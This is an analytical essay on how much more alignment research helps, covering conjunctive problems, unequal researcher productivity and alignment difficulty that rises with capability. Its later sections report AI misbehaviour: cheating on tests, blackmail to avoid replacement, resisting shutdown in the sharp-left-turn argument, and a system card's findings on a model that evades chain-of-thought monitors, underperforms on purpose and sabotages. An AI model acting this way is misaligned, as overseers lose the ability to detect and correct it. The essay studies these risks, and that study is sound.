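*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives economists a standard model of work in which every part matters. It is named after the O-rings that malfunctioned in a cold launch and caused the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components, to explode. In the model, a product requires n tasks, and each worker's skill q is the expected share of the product's value that survives their work. Expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together.

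The benefit of doing one task better is then proportional to how well people do all the others. If skill halves in two of the tasks, output falls by 75%, and so does the benefit of improving any other task. The same multiplication causes the increasing returns in the five-part problem. Suppose a researcher raises the chance of solving one part by 10 percentage points. This raises the chance of overall success by 0.6 points if each of the other four parts has a 50% chance of being solved, and by 6.6 points if each has a 90% chance.

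Kremer assumed that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker. The five-part model assumes the opposite within each part, where researcher-years add up regardless of who does the work. If one part of alignment needs an insight that few people could have, more researcher-years would barely raise the chance of solving it, and the product of the five chances would stay low. How much researchers differ is therefore a central question.

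Kremer's work does not prove that conjunctive problems have increasing returns either. He also considered a version in which output is the same product raised to a small power, so that returns to the skill of the whole workforce diminish. He thought that which version fits was an empirical question and that the answer probably varied by industry. In the five-part model, each part has diminishing returns, but multiplying the parts counteracts this, so whether overall returns increase or diminish depends on how much effort the field has already put in.

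The comparison is most useful for deciding where to assign researchers. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, another model of economic development, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If the inputs complement each other, a problem at any point can cut output substantially. Suppose four of the five parts have each received 20,000 researcher-years and the fifth only 100, and nobody yet knows which parts are solved. The chance of overall success is 11.6%. Spreading another 1,000 researcher-years over the first four parts adds 0.08 percentage points, while putting them all into the fifth adds 12.

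The field's total effort, the only measure of work in the basic models, can therefore be badly misleading. Splitting the same 80,100 researcher-years evenly would have given a 33% chance of success instead of 11.6%. People choosing what to work on need to know how neglected each part is, and the figure for the whole field can be off by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Shared difficulties and alternative routes

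The increasing returns depend on the parts' difficulties being independent. For example, if alignment is hard because AI systems are hard to understand, every part may be hard for the same reason. In the extreme case, all five parts have the same unknown difficulty and researchers solve them together. The parts then behave like a single problem with five times the work, and returns are logarithmic again.

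Parts can also be alternatives, as when five research programmes each aim at a complete solution and one success is enough. The chance of success is then one minus the chance that all five fail. The table shows the chance of success in each of these cases and, in brackets, the percentage points that the next doubling adds. Every column uses the same prior for each part.

| Total effort | All five needed, independent, researchers move on | All five needed, same difficulty | Any one of five enough, even split |
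|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5% (2.2) | 33% (7.5) | 86% (6.2) |
| 10,000 | 17% (12) | 58% (7.5) | 99% (0.9) |
| 100,000 | 84% (15) | 83% (7.5) | 100% (0) |

At 1,000 researcher-years, the chance of success is 1.5% if the parts are independent requirements and 86% if they are independent alternatives. No plausible change to the width of the prior has so large an effect.

Most beliefs will lie between these cases. Someone might think it equally likely that the five parts share one difficulty and that their difficulties are independent. If effort is split evenly among the parts, the next doubling then adds 4.1 points at 1,000 researcher-years, 6.4 at 10,000 and 14 at 100,000. Over 90% of the gain at 1,000 comes from the possibility that the difficulty is shared. A small field working on a problem whose parts must all be solved should therefore act mostly as though they will all turn out to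 be easy, since its work is nearly useless otherwise.

Uncertainty about the number of parts works similarly. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economic model of how households prepare for transformative AI, assumes that inventing such AI takes an uncertain number of breakthroughs of differing difficulty. The same idea applies to alignment. If the number of required parts is equally likely to be anything from one to five, 1,000 researcher-years split evenly among them give a 15% chance of success. If the number is known to be three, the average, the chance is 5.5%. Two thirds of the 15% comes from the case where there is only one part.

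Some parts of a problem may have more than one route to a solution, even when every part must be solved. If each of the five required parts has two independent routes, and researchers divide their time equally between them, the chance of overall success with 10,000 researcher-years rises from 6.3% to 24%. Kremer mentions a similar case in production, where a second pilot serves as a backup. A better first pilot then makes the second less valuable, which reverses the usual pattern in his model.

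The techniques that Dung and Mai examined are meant as alternatives, since each should be enough on its own. Developers can easily combine several of them, including human feedback, AI feedback and representation engineering. Debate and a method in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems fit less well with current training, because both assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change, so a technique that developers can't combine with today's methods could still be useful as a backup.

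But routes that look separate may share a requirement. Six of the seven need AI systems to generalise safely, so they are alternatives only after someone solves that problem. The exception is a proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, so companies would have strong reasons not to use them. For this route to succeed, the method must work and developers must also accept less capable systems.

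### Is alignment a conjunction?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, published a list of things that must go right for humanity to survive AGI. He calls ruin disjunctive because any one of many failures would be enough to cause it, which is the same as saying that survival is conjunctive. His list has three headings:

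- The world must be in a state where someone can use AI to make things good. For example, at least one leading organisation needs enough time to build and align its system, and no government may get in the way.
- Researchers must solve technical alignment well enough for good people to deploy AI safely. They have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before any AGI exists to study.
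- The organisations that build AGI must behave well internally. They have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great social and time pressure, and avoid leaking the technology.

He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI above 90% within our lifetimes.

Multiplying the chances of meeting many requirements gives a misleadingly low answer if the requirements are correlated. Soares accepts that they are, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and says that adding requirements cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet each requirement 95% of the time, and a 90% chance that it meets each only 30% of the time. With ten requirements, the chance of meeting all of them is 6%. Multiplying together the average chances for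 the ten requirements gives 0.004%.

The length of a list is weak evidence about the chance of success. Kremer notes that one can describe a waiter as doing one task with a skill of 0.97, or three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a skill of about 0.99 each. Splitting a requirement into smaller ones should leave the overall chance unchanged. It lowers the estimate only if people don't give the smaller pieces higher chances, which is an easy mistake when each one sounds difficult. Soares also notes that some of his items trade off against each other. For instance, a good enough technical solution might make good behaviour by the organisations less necessary.

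Catastrophe can also require several conditions to hold together. A commenter on his post objected that the argument omits the premise that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. *ai doom is not only disjunctive*, a self-described speculative post, argues that the risk from any particular AGI project is conjunctive and fairly low, while the risk from all projects over time is disjunctive and higher. If a catastrophe from one project requires three independent conditions, each with a 40% chance, the risk from that project is 6.4%. The risk of at least one catastrophe is 28% with five such projects and 73% with twenty. The post therefore emphasizes scalable alignment methods and limits on the number of projects.

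These lists include many requirements that alignment researchers cannot affect, and those requirements do not change the shape of the returns to research. If the two non-technical headings in Soares's list each had an independent 30% chance of going well, the chance of survival would rise by only 9% of any gain in the chance of solving technical alignment. A doubling that adds 6 points to the chance of a technical solution would add about half a point to the chance of survival, and the next doubling would add the same. Better policy would make each researcher more valuable, but returns to research would still be logarithmic. Relatedly, Großmann argues that aligned systems might not prevent harm, because new risks can emerge from the interactions between many people and machines.

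Increasing returns require several technical parts that compete for the same researchers, and it is unclear whether alignment has them. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is a long list of obstacles, but he writes that practically all of the difficulty lies in making a powerful AGI less than certain to kill everyone. He thinks developers who got that far could probably bring the risk under 5% with slightly more effort. If so, alignment has one dominant part, and the box model for a single problem is a good approximation. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that no single "magic" insight will solve the problem. That could be true if alignment has many required parts, but also if there are many partial safeguards that each remove some risk.

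If several parts are required, their difficulties are probably correlated, since most of them concern the same kind of AI system and the same group of researchers works on them. Returns would then be closer to logarithmic than a model with independent difficulties implies, at least while total effort is small. The case for working on neglected parts holds however correlated the difficulties are, because a required part that nobody works on will stop the whole effort even if it is easy.

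## Unequal researchers and how to measure effort

The basic models add up researcher-years as though each were worth the same. If a few people produce most of the results, a field can double its headcount while its output grows by much less. Quality-weighted effort instead counts each researcher-year in proportion to what it produces, so someone who produces ten times the average counts as ten average researchers. Estimating it requires knowing how unequal researchers are and whether new recruits will be more or less productive than the people already in the field.

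### How unequal scientists are

Lotka (1926), in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, counted the entries for 6,891 authors in an index of chemistry papers from 1907 to 1916 (those whose names began with A or B) and for 1,325 people in a list of outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900. In both sources, the number of people with n contributions was roughly proportional to 1/n². Close to 60% had one contribution, about a quarter as many had two, and about a ninth as many had three.

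In Lotka's data, the most productive 10% of chemists wrote about 53% of the papers, and the top 1% wrote about 16%. A 2015 study of 17,211 European researchers found that the top 10% wrote about half of all publications, according to *Lotka and the distribution of scientific productivity*.

Some people think AI safety is more unequal than this. A reader of McAleese's 2022 headcount cited Price's law, under which the square root of the number of people in a field make half of its contributions. In a field of 400, 20 people would make half of the progress. Lotka's 6,891 chemists do not fit this law, since the top 83 (the square root of 6,891) wrote only 18% of the papers.

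In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that research output at Bell Laboratories and other institutions was log-normal. He suggested that this inequality arises because publishing a paper requires clearing several hurdles in a row. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* lists the eight hurdles, from thinking of a good problem to persisting with a journal's requested changes. If the chances of clearing them multiply, someone who is 50% better than average at all eight will publish about 26 times as much as average.

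The exact shape of the distribution is still disputed. Zener (1970) found that a product of several factors, each with an upper limit, fitted publication data better than either a Pareto or a log-normal distribution. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) concluded that a log-normal usually seems to fit better than a power law, but that the data are often insufficient to tell. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, also found a log-normal distribution of publications among 26,876 Brazilian researchers, though all of them held a prestigious fellowship. The shape matters because the most productive people account for far more of the output under a Pareto distribution than under a log-normal one.

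Paper counts are a crude measure of research output, so in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) tried to measure productivity without them. They asked professors at about 150 US institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties, and inferred how productive the professors believed they were. Within broad fields, someone at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as someone at the 10th. The ratio fell to about 29 in narrower fields, after controlling for other differences.

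If productivity is log-normal, a ratio of 29 implies that, with equal funding and time, the top 10% of researchers would produce 51% of the output and the top 1% would produce 16%. These shares are almost the same as Lotka's, though the method is completely different. The match may be partly luck, because papers also depend on funding and time, and Bertolotti and colleagues regard their inequality estimates as plausible upper bounds.

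Output varies much more between people in some kinds of work than in others. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) reviewed research on many occupations and found that the top 1% of workers produced anywhere from 4% to over 80% of total output, compared with 3% to 3.7% in simpler jobs such as cook or mail carrier.

### Citations and ability

Citations are distributed even more unequally than papers, but they are a poor measure of ability. In a model from *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (2023), papers that already have citations attract more, and this alone produces a few very highly cited papers even if every author is equally able. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's post described citations as a winner-takes-most market, in which people cite the same paper even if it is barely better than the next best.

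Another commenter questioned whether a funder should pay much more for the best scientist because that scientist will get 1,000 more citations. The runner-up's work is probably not much worse, and the best scientist will end up using it. This is a good argument against weighting effort by citations. The weights should reflect how much a person's work advances the solution, whoever gets the credit.

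Paper counts have similar problems. Frota and colleagues found that inequality in publications rises steadily with career age, so some of the gap between researchers builds up over time. Successful people may attract more resources, which would make them look more able than they were at the start. In the same data, someone with twice as many papers had about 2.5 times as many co-authors, so crediting every paper in full to each author probably exaggerates how much the most prolific people did themselves. Lotka credited joint papers only to the senior author, which gave the assistants no credit. One chemist in his data had 346 papers in ten years, and Lotka noted that such numbers were not one person's unassisted work.

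### What doubling the headcount adds

Suppose output per person follows a Pareto law with index a, so that the share of people who produce more than q is proportional to 1/q^a. If people join the field in order of ability, the kth person to join produces an amount proportional to 1/k^(1/a). Adding these amounts up for a large field of N people gives a total that grows in proportion to

N^(1 − 1/a),

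provided that a is greater than 1. At a = 1.5 the exponent is one third, so doubling the headcount multiplies effort by 1.26. That is a third of a doubling, and under logarithmic returns it brings a third of the gain that a full doubling of effort would. The newest member produces only a third as much as the average member.

Returns to headcount are still logarithmic in this case, but the gain per doubling is smaller. In the earlier example, a field growing by 21% a year raised its chance of success by 2.8 percentage points each year, under a difficulty prior spanning three orders of magnitude. If a = 1.5 and people join in order of ability, the field's effort eventually grows by only 6.6% a year, and the yearly gain falls to 0.9 points.

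If recruits are instead a random sample of the same population, doubling the field doubles, on average, the number of people at each level of ability, so effort grows in proportion to N. McAleese used this assumption in 2022, when he fitted Lotka's law to posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. He got an exponent of 2.3 and concluded that doubling the number of researchers would double the number of posts. The Pareto index is one less than Lotka's exponent, so it is 1.3 here. If people joined in order of ability, the same data would imply that doubling the headcount adds only 17%. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, warned that people had misapplied the law to other fields, so the exponent is uncertain for alignment.

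The table compares these cases with a log-normal distribution that has the 29-to-1 ratio found by Bertolotti and colleagues. In the log-normal rows, the field grows from the best 5% of its potential recruits to the best 10%.

| How people join | Effort added by doubling the headcount | Share of the gain from doubling effort |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 100% |
| In order of ability, Pareto, a = 3 | 59% | 67% |
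| In order of ability, Pareto, a = 2 | 41% | 50% |
| In order of ability, Pareto, a = 1.5 | 26% | 33% |
| In order of ability, Pareto, a = 1.3 | 17% | 23% |
| In order of ability, log-normal | 39% | 47% |
| In order of predicted ability, log-normal, half of the variation predictable | 53% | 61% |

If researcher productivity is log-normally distributed, growth lowers a field's average productivity less when the field is small compared with its pool of recruits. Doubling the field from the best 0.1% of the pool to the best 0.2% raises total effort by 55%.

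The last row matters because nobody can rank recruits perfectly. The less employers can predict recruits' performance, the closer recruitment is to a random draw, and the closer effort is to growing in proportion to headcount. Daniel and Todd separate past performance, which includes luck, from the performance one could have predicted. Lottery winnings, for example, are very unequal, but nobody can increase them by choosing better ticket-holders.

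Daniel and Todd found the clearest evidence of predictable differences in science, where past citations predict future citations and prizes. That evidence is ambiguous, because scientists who are already cited would keep collecting citations even if ability played no part. Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad also predict later success in mathematics, and they are better evidence because students earn them before publishing anything. The review left Daniel and Todd a little less confident that very large predictable differences are widespread, though they still thought such differences were common in complex work.

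As an example from outside science, a commenter on their post described a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a small fee. Many inventors with poor ratings went ahead anyway. About 55% of the top-rated inventions succeeded commercially, compared with none of the lowest-rated. The experts could therefore recognise inventions that were likely to fail, but data on success or failure alone cannot show whether they could also identify the most valuable ones.

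In alignment, people may not join in order of ability. Many early researchers joined because they took the risk seriously when few others did and the field offered little money or prestige. If better pay and greater public concern now attract stronger candidates, average quality could rise as the field grows, and effort would then grow faster than headcount. But when the field was small, it could choose from the most motivated people, and a much larger field may have to lower its standards. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

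The correction for ability also applies only to some estimates. It is needed when the gain per doubling comes from a difficulty prior expressed in units of average work, because headcount then has to be converted into effort. Jurkovic instead guessed how much risk a workforce of 100,000 would remove, presumably allowing for the quality of its members, so reducing his gain per doubling to a third would count the same effect twice.

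### The Pareto version of the microdoom model

Jurkovic's post also included a model in which researchers have unequal impact. He assumed that the 350 people then in the field were together removing ten percentage points of existential risk, and that 10% of them had 90% of the impact. The mean is ten points divided by 350, or 286 microdooms averted per researcher. The median is 31 and the 90th percentile is 269, so more than 90% of researchers are below the mean.

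This is far more unequal than anything measured among scientists. The percentiles he published fit a Pareto curve with an index of about 0.74. If 350 people lie along that curve, the best researcher accounts for about a third of the total, which is more than three percentage points of existential risk. If the next 350 people continued along the same curve, they would add less than 3% to the field's effort. With the same mean and the log-normal distribution from the table, the median would be about 120 microdooms instead of 31.

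Jurkovic's Pareto model also gives an average value, not a marginal one, because it divides up credit for what the field has already achieved. A commenter objected that the results did not depend on the "ideal" size of the workforce, since another researcher should matter less if the ideal size were ten million instead of 100,000. The commenter was right about marginal estimates, but the model uses only the present headcount and the present total, so assumptions about future growth cannot affect it.

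Combining the model with his logarithmic one partly fixes this. In the logarithmic model, a newcomer of average quality averts 49 microdooms. One as productive as the median member, with 11% of the average quality, averts about 5, and one at the 90th percentile averts about 46. All three figures are too high for a growing field.

Someone who does not know where they will rank should estimate their expected impact from the average researcher's impact, not the median researcher's. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* makes this argument and adds that people who later learn they are unlikely to be among the most effective researchers may do better to switch careers. A commenter thought people could partly judge this in advance, for instance if they had already published research and could get into a top PhD programme. When output is very unequal, much of the expected value of trying comes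 from a small chance of being exceptional, so a trial period with little downside can be worthwhile even for someone who will probably leave.

Shockley pointed out that the best researchers might earn 50% to 100% more than average while producing at least ten times as much, so a laboratory gets the most research per dollar by hiring the most productive people, even at higher salaries. Whether this works for alignment depends on how well a laboratory can identify those people and how much of their output relies on colleagues whose contributions go unnoticed.

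### What counts as alignment effort

Engineers are the most obvious example of such colleagues. An engineer who makes five researchers 20% more productive adds as much as another average researcher, even if the engineer is not named on any paper. McAleese counted research engineers along with scientists, which seems right, but a measure based on publications would miss many of the engineers.

Differences between engineers may also be less persistent than differences between scientists. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) reports on a study at the SEI, a software research institute, which attributed half of the variation in programming effort to differences in skill and the other half to day-to-day variation in each person's work. Most of the extreme results were unusually slow, and the same people were seldom the best or the worst. Day-to-day variation largely averages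 out over a year, so a headcount of engineers could be less misleading than a headcount of scientists. But the study measured the effort needed to write programs, and engineers may differ much more in whether they build the right thing.

Compute, the processing power used to train and test AI models, is another input to research. In the model used by Bertolotti and colleagues, research needs both time and funding, and doubling both doubles a researcher's output. If the two matter equally and the field doubles its researchers without getting more funding for compute, output rises by only 41%, which is half a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Compute also supplies research labour, now that AI systems do some of the research.

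Unequal access to resources can make researchers look more unequal in ability than they are. Bertolotti and colleagues attributed only about half of the variation in scientific output to differences in productivity. They estimated that allocating existing funding and time better could raise total output by about 160%. If the same gain applied to a field's annual effort, it would equal 1.4 doublings without hiring anyone. The estimate is an upper bound based on hypothetical choices, so it is a weak basis for planning, but it suggests that a funder should consider who has access to compute before paying for more people.

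People outside the field also do relevant work. McAleese's count leaves out part-time safety staff, and academics who study why AI models fail may never describe themselves as alignment researchers. Todd estimated in 2022 that more than 100,000 people worked on AI capabilities, although McAleese thought far fewer were advancing the state of the art. If 1% of the work of 100,000 people helped with alignment, that would be 1,000 researcher-years a year, compared with the 600 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 count.

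Including that work would make total annual effort 2.7 times as large and cut the estimated value of one more researcher by the same factor. Doubling the dedicated field would then raise the total by only 38%, which is a little under half a doubling on a logarithmic scale. But if outside work mostly makes today's products more reliable and does little to align much more capable systems, an hour of it should count for much less than an hour in the dedicated field. Weighting effort therefore requires judging relevance as well as quality, and people who disagree about what a solution would look like will disagree about how much of this work to include.

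Difficulty has to be measured with the same definition of effort. Roger's estimate for steam-engine safety leaves out part-time contributors and does not weight people by ability. Someone who uses it as the median difficulty of alignment should leave out part-time contributors to alignment too. They can use an unweighted count of researcher-years if ability had about the same average and spread in both groups. If alignment depends more on a few exceptional people than steam-engine safety did, the field could match the steam engineers' person-years and still lack the people it needs.

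## When difficulty rises with AI capability

All the models so far treat the difficulty D as fixed. But aligning a chatbot may take far less work than aligning a system that can run a company or a laboratory, and AI keeps getting more capable. If difficulty rises with capability, the amount of work remaining could grow every year even if researchers do more each year.

### The ratio of effort to difficulty

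Let D₀ be the effort it takes to align today's most advanced systems, and G the factor by which difficulty has grown since, so that D = D₀ × G. The field is prepared for the systems of a given date if z/D is at least one. If belief about D₀ follows a box between x and y, the chance of being prepared is

ln(z ÷ (G × x)) ÷ ln(y/x).

Suppose effort grows by 21% a year, the same rate as the technical field's headcount, while difficulty doubles every year. Then ln z rises by 0.19 a year and ln G by 0.69. In a box five orders of magnitude wide, ln(y/x) is 11.5, so the chance of being prepared falls by (0.69 − 0.19) ÷ 11.5, or 4.4 percentage points a year.

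The table starts from the 3,500 researcher-years of work that technical researchers have done so far. It uses the invented problem's range of 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years for D₀.

| Yearly growth in difficulty | Yearly change in the chance (points) | Now | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.7 | 51% | 59% | 67% |
| 21% | 0 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 35% | −1.0 | 51% | 46% | 41% |
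| 100% | −4.4 | 51% | 29% | 7% |

Nobody has measured how fast D grows, if it grows at all. The 35% row shows the result if difficulty grows at the same rate as capabilities research, using the midpoint of one reader's estimate of that rate.

An extra doubling of total effort adds 6 points whatever G is, because ln z and ln G are separate terms in the formula. If difficulty doubles every year, those 6 points offset about 17 months of decline. To stop the decline, the field would have to double its total effort every year. That would take 3,500 researcher-years in the next year and 7,000 in the year after, and the technical field has perhaps 730 people.

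Holding capability constant for a year has the same effect as doubling effort once. The chance then rises by 1.7 points instead of falling by 4.4, a difference of about 6 points. When D is fixed, a year's delay helps only by giving researchers more time, which raises the chance by much less.

Within the box, rising difficulty lowers the chance of success without changing the value of one more researcher. Under a bell curve, that value can fall too. Suppose the median of D₀ is ten times present effort and the spread s is 1. Doubling effort now adds 8.4 percentage points to the chance of success. After five years in which difficulty doubles annually, it adds only 1.8, because difficulty has outpaced effort and success has become implausible. With s = 2, the gain falls only from 5.5 points to 3.7.

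### Solved for which systems?

If D depends on capability, anyone who claims that alignment is solved has to say for which systems. With 3,500 researcher-years of effort and the same box, the chance of being prepared is 51% for today's systems, 31% for systems ten times harder to align, 11% for systems a hundred times harder, and zero for systems a thousand times harder. Two people who put the chance at 51% and 11% may just be talking about different systems.

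At any fixed level of capability, D is a single number and the earlier formulas hold, so faster AI progress matters only because it brings the deadline forward. Fixing the level suits someone who thinks the first system of a certain kind will settle the outcome, for better or worse.

If AI keeps advancing after that, people need to be prepared at every later level too. When difficulty grows faster than effort, people who are prepared in year ten were also prepared in every earlier year, so the 7% in the last row is also the chance of being prepared throughout the ten years. When effort grows faster than difficulty, people are least likely to be prepared when AI systems first become able to cause a catastrophe, and each later year is safer.

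*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a 2023 post that expands Olah's scale, distinguishes two standards for whether an alignment method works "well enough". The first requires the method to keep working however intelligent the system becomes. The second requires only that it can align a system capable enough to reduce the risk from other AI, for example by exposing misaligned behaviour in other systems or by greatly improving cyberdefence. The second standard could be much easier to meet, but people who accept it still disagree about how capable such a system must be.

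### A staircase

The post ranks ten possible worlds by the least demanding technique that would be enough to align transformative AI.

| Level | What is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without reckless or antisocial goals |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Human feedback supplemented by feedback from AI |
| 4 | Methods that let people supervise work they could not check unaided |
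| 5 | The same, improved with research by AI systems |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects a model's internal processes |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise |
| 9 | Something other than deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

Beyond level 3, good behaviour under human supervision is no longer reassuring, because a capable system may have learned to look good to its supervisors. The levels only rank difficulty, so they cannot be converted into researcher-years. The post's author suspected large jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

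In 2023 the author thought that GPT-4 needed methods from level 2 or 3, which developers already used, but that its successor might need level 5. On this view, the alignment problem is to keep the methods in use ahead of the level that the newest systems require. That amounts to keeping z/D above one, except that D rises in steps, staying flat while existing methods work and jumping when they stop working. In the box, a single tenfold jump in D means a loss of 20 points, which a field growing at 21% a year would need twelve years to recover.

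### The sharp left turn

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) argues that difficulty will rise in one very large step. He expects that at some point an AI system will start performing well in situations far from those it was trained in, including in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's alignment will not carry over to the new situations along with its abilities.

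His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it did so by giving them appetites, such as hunger. When people became intelligent enough to reason about reproduction, they kept the appetites and invented contraception.

He also offers a reason to expect the same of AI. Many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, so different systems converge on similar abilities. No comparable pressure moves their goals towards the ones people want. A generally capable system also has reason to get around restraints, since it will achieve less of whatever it is pursuing if it lets people switch it off.

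In the ratio model, a jump in D and a loss of useful effort have the same effect. Suppose only a tenth of past alignment work still applies after the turn. The field then has 350 useful researcher-years instead of 3,500, and its chance of being prepared is 31% instead of 51%, just as if D had risen tenfold. But the two cases call for different responses. If D has risen, every kind of alignment work is still worth doing, whereas if only a tenth of the work carries over, a researcher-year spent on that kind of work is worth ten times what the usual formula gives. Soares takes something like the second view. He thinks alignment is about as hard as other scientific problems people have mastered, and is pessimistic because almost nobody works on the parts he considers central.

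*How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to the ten levels, describes levels 8 to 10 similarly. Researchers may learn to prevent deception in weaker systems, but the same methods may then fail on stronger ones. In that case, steady progress would be an illusion, and past effort would be a poor guide to z.

This view is hard to test before the turn happens. Soares predicted that AI systems would score better and better on measures of alignment beforehand, creating a false sense of security. He conceded that, inconveniently, his model implies sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a turn might too, though he could not specify the thresholds in advance.

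Others argue the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review that reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion, traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. On this reading, G depends on how developers use their systems as well as on how capable the systems are.

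### Evidence that better models are easier to align

During 2025, models became more capable and better behaved at the same time. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was nervous early that year because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) were deceiving users and cheating on coding tests. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that this trend later reversed.

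His best measure is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke the model under study into misbehaving, for instance by telling it that it will be shut down unless someone is harmed, and another judges the result. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned on this measure than the models from May, and Opus 4.5 was better again in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period. Simple changes to the training data reduced one group of failures, including blackmail to avoid replacement, to essentially zero.

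Leike calls the measure very imperfect and says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. Once people can't, he expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way. His team spent much of 2025 on how to supervise hard tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress. He is optimistic because his target is less capable than superintelligence: a model that is as good at alignment research as people are, and more trustworthy, which could then work on the harder problem.

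Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees that current models are well aligned but expects alignment to get substantially harder. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he revisits three routes to misalignment that he described in early 2024.

- Scaling up the initial training on text might create a misaligned agent by itself. He had given this a 5% to 10% chance of being catastrophic, and has lowered that to between 1% and 5%.
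- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character, which he had put at 10% to 15%. This has happened, but so far the characters have been easy to catch.
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, might select for agents that seek power and hide their aims. He had put this at 20% to 25%, and thinks developers have hardly begun that kind of training.

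If he is right, good results so far give little evidence about D, because the most dangerous kind of training has barely started. They do count against the view that alignment is already very hard for systems at today's level.

A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that alignment is easier than people expected, because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers learn from a fallen bridge. Progress has been smooth, so the commenter doubted that any new model would gain a decisive advantage. Someone objected that progress is a smooth exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. Another participant asked in what units, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. The ratio model doesn't depend on the units used for capability, because it uses only the factor by which each generation raises the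 effort required. If that factor is 1.5, and effort grows by more than that between generations, the field stays ahead.

The danger may grow even if models become easier to align. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are more aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. A more capable model does more work with less supervision, so a lower failure rate can cause as much harm as before.

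Extra effort may also achieve more than the wide box suggests. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks political will and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, and that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He is describing a large gain from a large effort, which implies little about the effect of adding one more researcher.

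### GPT-6 Astra

When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its own tests found the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
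| Attacked an off-limits decoy during very hard hacking tasks | 55% | 0% |
| Showed awareness of being tested, in the simulated coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

For the first row, OpenAI took real tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and had each model redo the final step, while another AI system simulated the tools. Astra was flagged for severe misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol. If Astra did a little over twice as much work as Sol, the two would have about the same number of severe incidents.

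The last row is a reason to doubt the others, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. But this check misses cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulated tasks by reading each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra controls that reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The measured improvement would disappear if the monitor's catch rate for Astra were only 47% of its catch rate for Sol. A drop that large seems unlikely for destructive actions, which OpenAI thinks are usually visible without the reasoning, but more plausible for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing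 poor safety research.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the company's internal monitors missed. Astra could also do much longer tasks without writing any reasoning, and the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of these tasks may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not know why Astra has more control over its reasoning. The company stressed that the findings on evasion come mostly from tests in which it asked for evasion. It also warned that if monitoring keeps getting harder at this rate, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

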